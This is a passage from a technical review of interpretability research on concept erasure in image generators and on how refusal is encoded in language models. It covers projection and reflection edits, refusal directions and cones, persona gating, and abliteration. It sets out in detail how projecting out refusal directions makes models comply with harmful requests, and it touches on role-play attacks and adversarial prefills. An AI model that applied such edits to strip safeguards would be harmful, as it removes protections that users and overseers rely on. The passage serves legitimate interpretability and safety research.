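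They call the loss of knowledge "destruction-based removal" and the redirection of the prompt "guidance-based avoidance". Their "avoidance" differs from aversion. A generator that does not respond to the word "church" but still includes churches in villages at the usual rate shows avoidance in their sense, although its behaviour is indifferent.

They erased ten objects and three art styles with seven methods, then tried several ways of bringing each concept back to look for remaining knowledge. They searched for an unusual input that would produce the concept, used the unedited model for the first 10 of 50 steps and the edited model for the rest, and added extra noise during generation. For five of the methods, the table gives the percentage of images in which a classifier recognised the concept. ESD-x retrains the parts of the generator that read the prompt, and ESD-u retrains the other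 parts.

| Method | Ordinary prompt | Optimised input | Image started by the unedited model | Extra noise | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 65.9 | 54.8 | 30.7 | 71.3 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 31.8 | 36.9 | 27.7 | 70.4 |
| Task vector | 2.2 | 6.2 | 6.1 | 11.0 | 60.4 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 6.3 | 21.2 | 1.1 | 52.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 52.2 |

All five methods seem to have worked on ordinary prompts, but the other tests show that both versions of ESD left much of the concept in place. Gradient ascent, which trains the model to assign lower probability to images of the concept, left hardly any of it but did the most harm to unrelated concepts.

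Some of these tests are stronger than others. An image started by the unedited model already contains part of the concept, so the edited model needs to retain less of the concept to finish it than to generate it from scratch. The noise figures use the best of 24 attempts per prompt, so the extra attempts may account for some of the increase.

The amount of knowledge a model retains about a concept doesn't determine whether it is indifferent or averse to that concept. A model that retains knowledge of what churches look like can draw them at the normal rate or less often. A model that has lost the ability to draw churches will leave them out of its villages, which counts as aversion if the baseline is the original model.

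Lu and colleagues also tracked what replaced each concept as they strengthened the edit. With gradient ascent and task vectors, the images kept moving away from the original concept and often settled on one particular substitute. With ESD, the images became varied, like those from an empty prompt, and strengthening the edit further changed them little. ESD's training target is a reflection, but on this evidence its outputs look more like the result of a projection.

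One possible reason is that most images from an empty prompt contain no church, so pushing them further from churches changes little. Lu and colleagues also trained ESD for 200 steps rather than the original 1,000, so their models may not have reached the reflected target.

### Neutral and opposite replacements

*EraseFlow* (Kusumba, Patel et al., 2025) offers a more direct comparison of indifference and aversion. Its method trains a generator to respond to an unwanted prompt as though it had received a different one, called the anchor. The paper proves that if the training succeeds perfectly, the unwanted prompt produces exactly the distribution of images that the anchor produced in the original model. Using an empty prompt as the anchor should therefore lead to indifference, with the original model's unconditional output as the baseline, while using the concept's opposite should lead to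 aversion.

Kusumba and colleagues erased nudity with several anchors, then used 142 test prompts, nearly all of which produced nudity in the unedited model:

| Anchor | Test images with nudity (%) |
|---|---|
| No edit | 93.7 |
| "A bowl of fruit" | 51.4 |
| "A mountain view" | 44.4 |
| "A red car" | 38.0 |
| Empty prompt | 9.8 |
| "A person in complete clothing" | 7.0 |
| "Fully Dressed" | 2.8 |

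They conclude that an opposite anchor gives a stronger signal for removing a concept. It did produce the lowest score, with nudity on about 4 of the 142 prompts, compared with about 14 for the empty prompt. But the score measures only whether nudity appears, so it inherently favours the opposite concept. An anchor of "Fully Dressed" teaches the generator to respond to a request for nudity with clothed people, which is a new preference. That may well be the better result for someone who wants a safe image generator, but it would be a failure for someone trying to remove a bias, despite the low score.

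The high figures for unrelated anchors reflect training that did not carry over fully to the test prompts, rather than indifference. If it had, a generator anchored to bowls of fruit would have produced fruit instead of nudity. It still produced nudity on half of the prompts, probably because it had learned a new response to the word "nudity" and many of the prompts use other words.

### Separating damage from aversion

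A low rate for the erased concept can also come from a generator that has stopped working. In George and colleagues' comparison, the method MACE had a perfect score for forgetting art styles, but its accuracy on unrelated prompts was 1 per cent, against 89 per cent for the unedited model. The problem was also visible in the distance between distributions, which was above 67,000 for MACE and between 130 and 400 for most other methods.

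Less severe damage is easier to miss because it is often concentrated in concepts close to the erased one. In *Fine-Grained Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion-based Foundation Models*, Thakral, Glaser and colleagues (2025) erased nine kinds of dog, flower and bird, one at a time. ESD removed the target completely every time, but accuracy on the five most similar kinds fell to between 4 and 48 per cent. Their own method, which is designed to protect similar concepts, kept that accuracy at about 90 per cent or higher, so the loss is avoidable.

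Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025) tested six erasure methods in *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, using 5,056 prompts that combine objects with sizes, colours and materials. Accuracy on concepts that should have been kept fell from about 92 per cent to between 53 and 67 per cent, and it fell most for the concepts closest to the erased one. Properties also moved from one object to another. When asked for a wooden bench and a bird after benches were erased, one model drew a wooden bird, which would count as a success if the test only checked for benches.

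A breakdown of the whole generator should affect unrelated concepts as much as similar ones. Losses that are smaller for concepts less similar to the erased one suggest that the edit acted on features the concepts share, such as the general shape of a dog. But either removing or reversing those features could produce this pattern, so it doesn't distinguish indifference from aversion.

### What the geometry predicts for language models

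We can combine the holiday example with the three arrangements of coefficients that have the same gap of 10. Suppose the model's odds of picking Lisbon depend only on the coefficient, and equal steps in the coefficient multiply the odds by equal amounts. The model picks Lisbon 10 per cent of the time at the neutral coefficient (odds of 1 to 9) and 60 per cent of the time with the bias (odds of 3 to 2), so a step of 10 multiplies the odds by 13.5.

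| Biased and neutral coefficients | Lisbon picks in 200 trials, unedited | After projection | After reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | 120 | 20 | 1.6 |
| 5 and −5 | 120 | 58 | 20 |
| 20 and 10 | 120 | 1.6 | 0.01 |

Plain projection produces indifference in the first model and aversion in the third. It leaves much of the bias in the second model, where reflection produces indifference.

The aversion in the third model is a prediction, and there does not seem to be a published case of plain projection making a language model averse to a concept. The prediction assumes that the odds keep changing at the same rate below the neutral point, where the model may have had little or no training. In Gemma 2 9B, where projection moved harmful requests well past the harmless average, the main result was repetitive text. Reflection has produced the opposite behaviour by making chat models refuse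 more harmless requests, but this is expected from its definition.

A direct test would use a model whose biased and neutral coefficients are both well above zero. The researcher would apply a plain projection, which sets the coefficient to zero, and an affine projection, which sets it to the neutral value, at the same place and along the same direction. If the prediction is right, the plain edit should give about two Lisbon picks in 200 trials and the affine edit about 20, and the replies should be coherent under both.

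## What the edits show about how refusal is encoded

The holiday example assumed that the odds of picking Lisbon change steadily on both sides of the neutral coefficient, but refusal may not work that way. If a model stops refusing after an edit, later layers must have been using the coefficient, directly or indirectly. We don't yet know what a negative coefficient would do.

### Three hypotheses

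The refusal direction could be a two-sided scale. Positive coefficients would push the model towards refusing, and negative ones would represent an opposite, such as eagerness to help. It could instead be a one-sided switch, where a large enough positive coefficient triggers refusal and negative ones do nothing. Or the model could have several refusal directions, each contributing only part of the effect.

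If the neutral coefficient is zero, an edit along one direction should have these effects on a harmful request:

| Edit | Two-sided scale | One-sided switch | Several directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | More refusal | More refusal | More refusal, whichever direction one adds |
| Projection | As willing as on a harmless request | As willing as on a harmless request | Less refusal, but often some left |
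| Reflection | More willing than on a harmless request | Same as projection | Depends on whether negative contributions count |

Addition can't separate the hypotheses, although it is the most common experiment.

As an example of the last column, suppose three directions contribute 5, 3 and 2 to a total of 10, and the model refuses if the total is above 4. Projecting out the first direction leaves 5, so the model still refuses. Reflecting it gives −5 + 3 + 2 = 0, so the model answers. But if later layers treat negative contributions as zero, the total after reflection is also 5, and the model still refuses.

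So even if refusal is encoded along several directions, each one could be either a scale or a switch. The example also shows that reflection can work better than projection just by cancelling what the other directions contribute, without taking the total below neutral.

To tell whether a model encodes refusal as a scale or a switch, we need a measure that can keep falling after the model stops refusing. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026) uses the log-odds of refusal, which are zero when refusing and not refusing are equally likely and have no lower limit. On 64 harmful prompts, the average was 4.9 before any edit (odds of about 140 to 1 in favour of refusing), −4.1 after projection at one layer (about 58 to 1 against) and −12.6 after projection at every layer (about 310,000 to 1 against).

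So a coefficient of zero does not give even odds of refusal. Projection may have overshot the neutral point, but the model is presumably also very unlikely to refuse ordinary harmless requests, so their log-odds are needed for comparison. The log-odds also exaggerate the change in behaviour. When the model wrote full replies, it still refused 6.3 per cent of the prompts after projection, down from 93.8 per cent.

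### Continuous and binary features

Arditi has suggested that some features are continuous and others binary, while stressing that this is a rough mental model and may be wrong. Sentiment is the continuous example, ranging from very bad to extremely good, and steering works in both directions. Refusal is the binary example. Adding the refusal direction turns refusal on, and projecting the direction out makes more sense than negative steering for turning it off.

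The evidence on sentiment fits this well. *Conceptors for Semantic Steering* (2026) compared a sentiment vector with its reverse. The original had a win ratio of 0.64 on positive prompts and 0.16 on negative ones, while the reversed vector had 0.21 and 0.72. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) also treats sentiment and size as features that scale both ways. It notes that magnitude may mean something different for categories with no natural order, such as languages or animals.

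There is also some reason to expect features to be one-sided, with a clear meaning in only one direction. *Interpretable Steering of Large Language Models with Feature Guided Activation Additions* (2025) broke a steering vector for praise into smaller features. The positive ones were related, such as encouragement and good wishes, while the negative ones were a mix that included crime terms, humour and possessive pronouns. Text without praise can be about almost anything, so a negative coefficient has no single property to represent. The same is true of replies that aren't refusals.

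A feature can also look one-sided because of the tool used to find it. Researchers often split activations into features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild each activation from a small number of learned directions. Most versions allow only non-negative amounts of each direction. *AbsTopK* (2025) points out that these versions have to split a two-sided concept, such as male and female, into two features or lose one side. It allows negative amounts instead. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), allowing negative amounts reduced the error by 30 to 40 per cent on synthetic data but increased it on activations from real language and vision models. Real features may be less two-sided than *AbsTopK* assumes, although differences in training could also explain the result.

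However, refusal behaviour isn't strictly binary. A model can also deflect a question, which a single on-off switch for refusal doesn't obviously account for. In *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, Khindkar and Povarova (2026) asked Gemma 2 9B questions about itself, such as what its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) contains. A judge model classed 65 per cent of the replies as formal refusals and 35 per cent as deflections. After the researchers disabled features associated with such questions, 40 per cent were refusals, 50 per cent were deflections and 10 per cent were neither.

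A smooth response to steering also doesn't show whether refusal is encoded as a two-sided scale or a switch. If each prompt had a sharp threshold at a different coefficient, the overall refusal rate would still rise gradually as more prompts crossed theirs. The same ambiguity applies to the results in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026). Reversing the sign of several behaviour vectors roughly reversed their side effects on safety, so vectors that had made attacks on the model more successful now made them less successful. A two-sided scale would produce this result, but so would a switch if some prompts started just above the threshold and others just below it.

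### Unrelated features at opposite ends

The negative half of a direction could also represent something unrelated to the positive half. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues (2022) trained small networks that had to store more features than they had dimensions. One arrangement the networks learned was the digon, in which two features point in opposite directions along the same line.

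To see how this works, let a be the amount of furriness in an input and b the amount of tax law, and store both in one number:

x = a − b

A later layer can recover fur as max(0, x), which replaces negative values with zero, and tax law as max(0, −x). If a text contains 3 units of fur and no tax law, x is 3, and the layer recovers 3 for fur and 0 for tax law. If it contains 3 units of tax law and no fur, x is −3, and the layer recovers 0 for fur and 3 for tax law. If it contains 3 units of both, x is 0 and both features are lost, so this arrangement works only if the features rarely occur together.

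If a model encoded fur and tax law at opposite ends of one direction, projecting out that direction would erase both features. Reflection would turn a text about cats into one about tax law, even though tax law is not the opposite of fur.

Pairs of features that point in opposite directions can also mislead a researcher who ignores sign when comparing directions. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) examined a toy network with two such pairs, called digons, whose cosines were −0.9998 and −0.9999. A sparse autoencoder learned a single direction for each pair. One of these directions almost exactly matched both features in its pair when sign was ignored, but it activated for only one of them.

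It is unknown how common digons are in language models. Elhage and colleagues are unsure what carries over from their toy networks to real ones, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) adds that how features are arranged changes with the training objective and the data. Features that tend to occur together can form clusters or cycles instead of digons.

Khindkar and Povarova provide the nearest example for refusal. They trained a linear classifier to separate harmful requests from questions about the model itself, both of which Gemma normally refuses. Along the resulting direction, the average coefficient was 81 for harmful requests, −78 for questions about the model, and 3 for neutral questions. A reflection would move a harmful request to about where questions about the model normally lie, so Gemma might still refuse, but for a different reason.

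This is less surprising than it looks, because the classifier was trained to separate the first two groups, and a group unrelated to either would probably fall near the middle anyway. Khindkar and Povarova also didn't reflect activations along this direction, so we can only guess how that would affect the replies.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

If a model has several refusal directions, different kinds of refusal should give different ones. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues tested this with eleven sets of prompts in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026). Some are requests for harmful help, such as with crimes or hate speech. Others call for non-compliance because they are incomplete, have no determinate answer, need an ability the model lacks or treat the model as a person. One set tests over-refusal, which is when a model refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous. For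 each set, Joad and colleagues computed a difference in means from 32 prompts that call for refusal or non-compliance and 32 harmless ones.

In Gemma 2 9B, the cosines between these directions were mostly 0.4 to 0.6, or angles of about 53 to 66 degrees. Sampling error can't explain the differences, since recomputing a direction from other prompts of the same kind gave average cosines above 0.95.

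They then added each direction while each model responded to 200 prompts, half harmful and half harmless. Whichever direction they added, Gemma refused at least 92 per cent of the harmful prompts and at least 92 per cent of the harmless ones. Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B behaved similarly, except that the direction for incomplete requests had a weaker effect in Llama and almost none in Qwen.

Joad and colleagues conclude that the directions act as one shared control knob. But they edited the model at a strength that pushed refusal rates close to 100 per cent, which hides some of the differences between the directions. At less than a third of that strength, Gemma refused 38 per cent of harmless prompts when edited along any of three directions, but 82 per cent when edited along the one for unqualified professional advice.

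Projection gave a different picture. The table shows the percentage of previously refused prompts that each model no longer refused:

| Direction projected out | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| From one kind of refusal (lowest to highest of eleven) | 0–14.1 | 14.1–39.1 | 0.9–73.5 |
| From a mixture of all eleven | 81.1 | 69.5 | 87.1 |

In Gemma, then, adding any one direction was enough to cause refusal, but removing any one of them hardly reduced it.

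A simple model would explain this. In it, each direction is an equal mixture of a core that all eleven share and a part of its own, and the core and the separate parts are all at right angles to each other. Any two directions then have a cosine of 0.5, and each is 45 degrees from the core. Adding any of them raises the coefficient along the core. But if an activation has a coefficient of 10 along the core and zero along the other parts, projecting out one direction lowers the core coefficient only to 5. Averaging all eleven directions shrinks the separate parts relative to the core and gives a direction 17 degrees from it. Projecting out this average direction instead lowers the core coefficient to 0.8.

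In general, for an activation like this one, an edit of strength λ along a direction at an angle θ to the core acts on the core with a strength of

λcos²θ

At 45 degrees, cos²θ is a half, so projection (λ = 1) removes half of the core component and reflection (λ = 2) removes all of it. Reflection along a misaligned direction can therefore remove the core component as fully as projection along the correct one. This is another possible reason why reflection suppressed refusal more than projection in most of Rocchetti and Ferrara's models, and it doesn't require the models to encode an opposite of refusal.

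Joad and colleagues' projection results are less consistent than the table suggests. They made the mixed direction with a separately chosen set of harmless prompts, which may explain part of its advantage. In another test, projecting out a safety direction removed most refusals on safety topics but left refusal rates of roughly 0.3 to 0.5 for the four kinds of request that are not about safety. Most single directions in the table have a much smaller effect, so the result must depend heavily on the prompts.

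The researchers used sparse autoencoders to look directly for a core shared by all eleven kinds of refusal. For each kind, they ranked Gemma's 16,384 learned features by how much more often each was active on refused prompts than on answered ones. Depending on the layer, between 878 and 893 of the top 1,000 features were the same for all eleven kinds. This may overstate the overlap. If many features were never active on either group of prompts, they would tie at zero, and the same ones could fill the last places in every top 1,000.

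The directions differ most clearly in the wording of the refusals they produce. All of Gemma's refusals cited its limitations as an AI with the direction for requests that treat the model as a person, while 76 per cent treated the prompt as unclear with the direction for incomplete requests. The pattern was weaker in Llama.

Khindkar and Povarova also found that the wording of a refusal can change separately from the decision to refuse. They added a harmfulness direction while Gemma responded to ten questions about itself that it already declined. Gemma still refused more than 80 per cent of the time, but words about harm and safety rose from 2.6 to 10.4 per 100 tokens. Adding random directions of the same size gave 1.1 to 2.2.

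These results support the view that refusal is encoded in several directions with a shared effect, though the directions are not interchangeable. When Khindkar and Povarova disabled 250 features associated with harmful requests, refusal of those requests fell from 100 to 55 per cent, while refusal of questions about the model stayed at 100. Disabling 250 features associated with questions about the model cut refusal of those questions to 35 per cent and left refusal of harmful requests at 95. Wang and colleagues found that removing a safety subspace had little effect on refusals that a prompt had told the model to give.

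### Refusal cones

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions instead of calculating them from averages. Their method starts with a random direction and repeatedly adjusts it towards set goals. Adding the direction should make the model refuse harmless requests, and projecting it out should make the model answer harmful ones while barely changing its replies to harmless ones.

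They extended the search from single directions to cones. A cone contains every combination

r = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ

where the b's are directions at right angles to each other and none of the a's is negative. With two directions, the cone is a quarter of a plane. It contains (0.6, 0.8) but not (0.6, −0.8).

Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions in all the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested, and measured each cone's effect by sampling 256 directions from it. The least effective of these directions became weaker as the number of dimensions grew, especially in the smaller Qwen models.

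The cone has no negative half because Wollschläger and colleagues excluded negative amounts in advance, reasoning that they might work against refusal. Its shape therefore doesn't show what happens on the negative side, so it isn't evidence that refusal is a one-sided switch.

Projecting out one direction can stop refusal even when many others can cause it, if the model refuses only when the directions' total contribution exceeds a threshold. Suppose three directions contribute 4 each and the threshold is 10. Removing any one leaves 8, so the model no longer refuses. On a harmless request with a total of zero, adding more than 10 along any one of them causes refusal. Projecting out the category directions in Joad and colleagues' study mostly didn't stop refusal, but Wollschläger and colleagues' search had selected for directions whose removal does.

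Two directions at right angles might still be parts of one mechanism. Projecting out one doesn't directly change the coefficient along the other, but Wollschläger and colleagues found that the coefficient changed in later layers because their input was different. They therefore introduced a stricter condition, representational independence. Two directions meet it if projecting out either one leaves the cosine similarity between the activations and the other direction unchanged at every layer.

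They found several directions that came close to meeting this condition and still affected refusal more than random ones did. In Gemma 2 2B, projecting out more of these directions together suppressed more refusal, and projecting out four or more worked better than projecting out the ordinary difference-in-means direction. Projecting out several difference-in-means directions from different layers did not produce a similar improvement. This is the best evidence that refusal has several partly separate mechanisms, rather than one direction that has been estimated in several ways.

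Refusal also seems to involve more than one direction in reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. A forum post, *Exploring the multi-dimensional refusal subspace in reasoning models*, reports that projecting out one direction no longer removes refusal in recent models, particularly those with more than four billion parameters, but that projecting out several does. *A Case Study of How Intuition and Reasoning Interact in Language Models* identified separate directions in GPT-OSS-120B for harmfulness, whether the reasoning fits the prompt, and refusal. The refusal direction separated the prompts best but was unreliable for steering.

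### Persona directions that gate refusal

A direction can also affect refusal without being a refusal direction. Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, studied personas, the characters that models adopt in conversation. They computed a direction for a compliant persona from contrasting instructions, added it to two models, and tried to restore refusal on 313 harmful prompts:

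| Edit | Llama 3.1 8B, refused (%) | Qwen2.5 7B, refused (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4 | 69.0 |
| Persona added | 1.6 | 31.9 |
| Persona added, refusal direction added at an earlier layer | 2.6 | 23.0 |
| Persona added, refusal direction added at a later layer | 42.8 | 69.6 |
| Persona added, then projected out at the same layer | 96.8 | 67.1 |
| Persona added, then projected out two layers later | 85.9 | 75.7 |
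| Persona added, random direction projected out two layers later | 1.6 | 32.3 |

Zhong and Li conclude that the persona acts as a gate. A refusal signal forms early in the model, and the persona determines in later layers whether the model refuses. This would explain why strengthening the signal before the gate didn't help, while strengthening it after the gate did.

The recovery to 96.8 per cent in Llama is the most impressive result, but it is weak evidence. The projection came immediately after the addition at the same layer, so it only deleted the vector Zhong and Li had just added. The recovery from projecting two layers later is more informative, because the layers in between had already received the altered activations. None of the experiments removed the persona direction from an otherwise unedited model, so they show that adding a compliant persona can block refusal but leave open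 whether refusal normally depends on one.

Zhong and Li also argue that the persona vector can't simply be cancelling the refusal component, because its cosine with the refusal direction is only −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen. But how much of the component the vector cancels also depends on its length. With a cosine of −0.18, adding a vector of length 100 lowers the refusal coefficient by 18, which is more than the gap of 10 between harmful and harmless requests in the earlier examples.

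Some of the drop in refusals also came from damage to the model. With the persona added, Llama complied with 42 per cent of the prompts, and another 56 per cent of its replies were classified as degenerate output.

*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* gives independent evidence that two directions are involved. In Falcon-Mamba 7B, which is not a transformer, strengthening refusal cut the success rate of role-play attacks to 38 per cent. Projecting out a persona direction alone left it at 79.5 per cent, but doing both cut it to 17.5 per cent. The paper's persona direction had a cosine of 0.65 with refusal in Llama 3.1 8B, the same model in which Zhong and Li found −0.18. The two studies used different prompts and evidently used "persona direction" for different things.

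Gating supports the view that refusal involves several directions, but not that they all have the same effect. In a simple version, refusal is the signal multiplied by the gate. If the gate is at zero, then doubling, projecting out or reflecting the signal doesn't change refusal, and an experimenter could wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use the refusal direction.

### From an opposite behaviour to an encoded opposite

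It is tempting to argue that if reflection produces the opposite behaviour, the model must encode an opposite. That conclusion needs four premises:

1. After reflection, the model shows the opposite behaviour compared with a stated baseline, and not just less of the original one.
2. Reflection has taken the coefficient past the neutral point, and not just up to it.
3. The model's activations also take such values on ordinary text, so training has shaped how it responds to them.
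4. Later layers produce the behaviour because they treat the negative coefficient as the opposite concept.

For refusal, the first premise is doubtful. Reflection could reduce refusal of harmful requests simply by removing the positive coefficients that cause it. The models in Rocchetti and Ferrara's study also refused more harmless requests after reflection, which looks more like a reversal. But if harmless requests start with negative coefficients, reflection makes those coefficients positive, and experiments with addition had already shown that positive coefficients cause refusal. The increase therefore provides no new evidence about the effect of negative coefficients. The relevant evidence would be a model that became more willing to answer harmful requests than it normally is to answer harmless ones.

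The second premise can fail when the reference point is not zero. In the (5, −5) case, reflection moves harmful requests only to the harmless average, so the negative coefficient represents the absence of refusal rather than its opposite. An affine reflection around the harmless average would move them to −15 and so test the region beyond neutral.

That region raises the problem in the third premise. If ordinary prompts never produce a coefficient of −15, training has given that value no meaning, and the model's response to it may be an accident. The repetitive replies Dang and Ngo got from Gemma show how badly a large displacement can turn out. A researcher can check whether low values have a meaning by measuring the coefficient on a wide range of ordinary text and seeing whether the lowest-scoring passages have anything in common.

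Reflection can produce an unusual activation even when the resulting refusal coefficient is common. For example, a request for help with a crime may end up with a refusal coefficient typical of a recipe request while the rest of the activation still represents a crime, a combination that few training texts would have produced.

The fourth premise fails if later layers respond nonlinearly. Take a harmful request with a coefficient of 10 and four ways in which a later layer might respond to it:

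| Response of the later layer | No edit | Projection | Reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| The coefficient itself | 10 | 0 | −10 |
| The coefficient if positive, otherwise zero | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| The coefficient's size, ignoring its sign | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| An unrelated feature that responds only to negative values | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Only the first response is a two-sided scale. In the last response, reflection produces new behaviour because it activates another feature, as in a digon, where two features point in opposite directions along the same line. If that feature made the model more talkative or agreeable, the result could easily be mistaken for the opposite of refusal.

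Real layers also combine many coefficients at once. Wollschläger and colleagues found that directions at right angles affect each other in later layers, so a reflection along one direction can change behaviour through another. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) reports a mild asymmetry. Some small pushes along a direction improved Gemma 2 2B's score on a general knowledge test, but reversing the sign eliminated the gains or turned them into losses. The paper attributes this to an interaction between the added concept and the ability being tested.

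Grammatical number in BERT fits these premises much better than refusal does. Singular and plural subjects are both common in ordinary text and appear to lie on opposite sides of zero, and Hao and Linzen's edit made BERT predict the wrong verb far more often than guessing would. The edit also enlarged the coefficients, which weakens the third premise, but unfamiliar activations would probably not cause such consistent errors for both kinds of subject.

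## Other reasons an edit can reverse a behaviour

Hao and Linzen designed their edit of BERT to change the sign of its coefficients. But an ordinary projection can also reverse a behaviour, for reasons unrelated to where the neutral point lies.

### A direction that carries other traits

A refusal direction picks up everything that differs on average between harmful and harmless requests, so projecting it out can change traits that nobody meant to edit. Suppose that a unit vector t tracks optimism. Taking the dot product of t with the edited activation gives the new optimism coefficient:

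t·x′ = t·x − λ(r·x)(r·t)

The factor r·t is the cosine between the two directions. If it is −0.2 and the refusal coefficient is 10, projection raises the optimism coefficient by 2, so an optimism coefficient of −1 becomes +1. In this example, the edit sets the refusal coefficient to exactly zero but reverses the sign of the optimism coefficient.

Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, looked for side effects of this kind in a task unrelated to refusal. Each model played the research director of an investment fund and bet on whether a company's shares would rise or fall. It also stated its confidence and wrote one sentence arguging against its own decision. All the models read the same fixed set of analysts' reports. The models were Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 30B, each in its original version and an abliterated version from the same developer. The four models made 21,600 decisions in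 total, covering 60 companies on the Warsaw Stock Exchange over 18 weeks, with five attempts at each decision.

| Change after abliteration | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Bets on a rise (percentage points) | +12.2 | +7.4 |
| Average stated confidence (scale of 0 to 1) | −0.008 | +0.109 |
| Words of doubt per 100 words of self-criticism | −0.95 | −2.17 |
| Bets looking only one week ahead (percentage points) | −0.2 | −42.0 |

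The rise in optimism is the firmest result, because Fafuła predicted it before collecting the data. A rising market can't explain it, since both versions of each model read the same reports. In weeks when the market fell, the abliterated versions were still more optimistic than the originals, by 9.0 points in Gemma and 10.3 in Qwen.

The evidence for the opposite shifts in confidence is more tentative. Fafuła had planned to count decisions with a confidence of 0.45 or lower, but the models almost never gave confidence that low. Gemma's average confidence changed by less than a hundredth of the scale. The share of its decisions with a confidence of 0.60 or lower grew from 16 to 30 per cent, but Fafuła chose that threshold after seeing the data.

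Fafuła proposes explaining the opposite shifts by measuring how far the refusal direction overlaps with a direction for optimism or caution in each model. The overlap alone probably wouldn't explain them, because in the formula the side effect also depends on the refusal coefficient. Two models with the same overlap would shift in opposite directions if the market reports had a positive refusal coefficient in one and a negative coefficient in the other. This is plausible, as Dang and Ngo found both positive and negative average coefficients for harmless prompts. The market reports could have nonzero refusal coefficients even though the original models never refused the forecasting task.

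This experiment lacks a control version of each model with a random direction removed. Without it, we can't tell whether the refusal direction itself affects optimism or whether any edit of that size would have made the models more optimistic. The developer's procedure is also not fully public, so it may have differed between Gemma and Qwen.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* tested whether models can detect a concept that researchers have inserted into their activations. Weakening the refusal direction improved detection by an average of 32.9 points in Gemma 3 27B at one insertion strength, but hardly at all in OLMo. The same control, with random directions of the same size, mostly gave no improvement, so the refusal direction seems to carry something relevant to this task.

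The control results were less clear in *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026), which studies whether a model can tell that someone else wrote the opening of its reply. Unedited models were more likely to say they intended an ordinary reply than one with an inserted opening, and projecting out the refusal direction nearly eliminated this gap in six models. In Gemma 3 27B, projecting out random directions left an average gap of 17.6 points, compared with 2.4 for the refusal direction. But in Qwen3 14B, a random direction narrowed the gap by about as much as the refusal direction did, so the result for that model is poor evidence that refusal is related to recognising one's own words.

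If the refusal direction does better than random ones, a researcher can test the suspected overlap by removing from r the part that points along t, then projecting again. If the side effect disappears, the overlap caused it; otherwise, later layers must connect the two traits in some other way. The side effect may often remain. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) tested vectors for seven behaviours for their effects on the other six, in four models and at seven depths. The cosine between two vectors had a rank correlation of only 0.29 with the effect of one on the other's behaviour, and the correlation was 0.04 when Raj compared only sizes, ignoring signs. A small cosine therefore doesn't guarantee a small side effect, so researchers have to measure the other behaviour directly.

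### Differences that come from the software

Fafuła also found two cases in which the software around a model had changed its behaviour. In a pilot study, abliteration appeared to remove the model's doubt, but the original and abliterated models had been compressed with different tools. With uncompressed models, Gemma's stated confidence moved in the opposite direction. The pilot model also changed its bet between repeated attempts in 45 per cent of cases, compared with 5 to 9 per cent for the uncompressed models.

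The other problem was in the chat template, the file that arranges instructions and messages into the text a model receives as input. The abliterated Gemma came with an older template, which put brackets and stray formatting codes around the instructions. Fafuła noticed this by comparing the number of tokens each model was given, then discarded the run and repeated it with the original template.

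Researchers who make the edit themselves can check for such problems by running the model through the whole editing process with λ = 0, which should change nothing. If the resulting model behaves differently from the original, the difference comes from the software, not the direction.

### Inputs that respond in opposite ways

An edit can have the intended effect on average and still do the opposite on many inputs. Suppose an edit meant to raise a score raises it by 3 on 60 questions and lowers it by 2 on another 40. The average effect of +1 looks like a modest success and hides the 40 reversals.

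Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration of this in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. They tested Llama 2 7B and a Qwen model on 40 sets of multiple-choice questions, most of them about attitudes and personality traits. For each question, they added a vector for the trait at seven strengths, from −1.5 to 1.5, and fitted a line to the gap between the two answers' scores. A negative slope meant that the vector had the opposite of its intended effect, and in several sets almost half of the questions had one.

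Part of the cause was the format of the questions. The vector often worked better when the answer showing the trait was labelled A instead of B, or "Yes" instead of "No", but the label that worked better varied by trait. This happened even though Tan and colleagues had balanced the labels when computing the vectors. The vector was the same for every question, so the differences must have come from how the rest of the model responded to it.

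*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) later confirmed the problem, finding that between 29 and 43 per cent of samples moved the wrong way, depending on the type of prompt used to compute the vectors. A 2026 follow-up, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found a way to predict the problem by comparing each vector with the individual differences averaged to produce it. Fewer samples moved the wrong way when these differences pointed in similar directions. The average of scattered differences was a poor guide to the change required for any one input.

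Researchers can control for this by reporting the share of inputs that moved in each direction as well as the average, and by repeating the test with the answer labels swapped.

It also helps to test each input alongside its opposite. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, used a vector meant to make models less sycophantic. For each of 64 facts, they wrote one prompt in which the user was wrong and another in which the user was right. They scored two models in two ways. In all four cases, the vector improved the score when the user was wrong, but in three it also lowered the score when the user was right. In those three cases, the models seem to have become more inclined to contradict the user, which reverses sycophancy rather than removing it. Someone who had tested only mistaken users would have missed this and concluded that the models had become more truthful.

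Researchers call an edit specific if it changes only the intended behaviour. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) distinguish three parts of specificity: whether the model keeps its general abilities, keeps closely related behaviours, and keeps those related behaviours on unusual inputs. They edited four models to stop them refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous, then checked whether the models still handled harmful requests safely.

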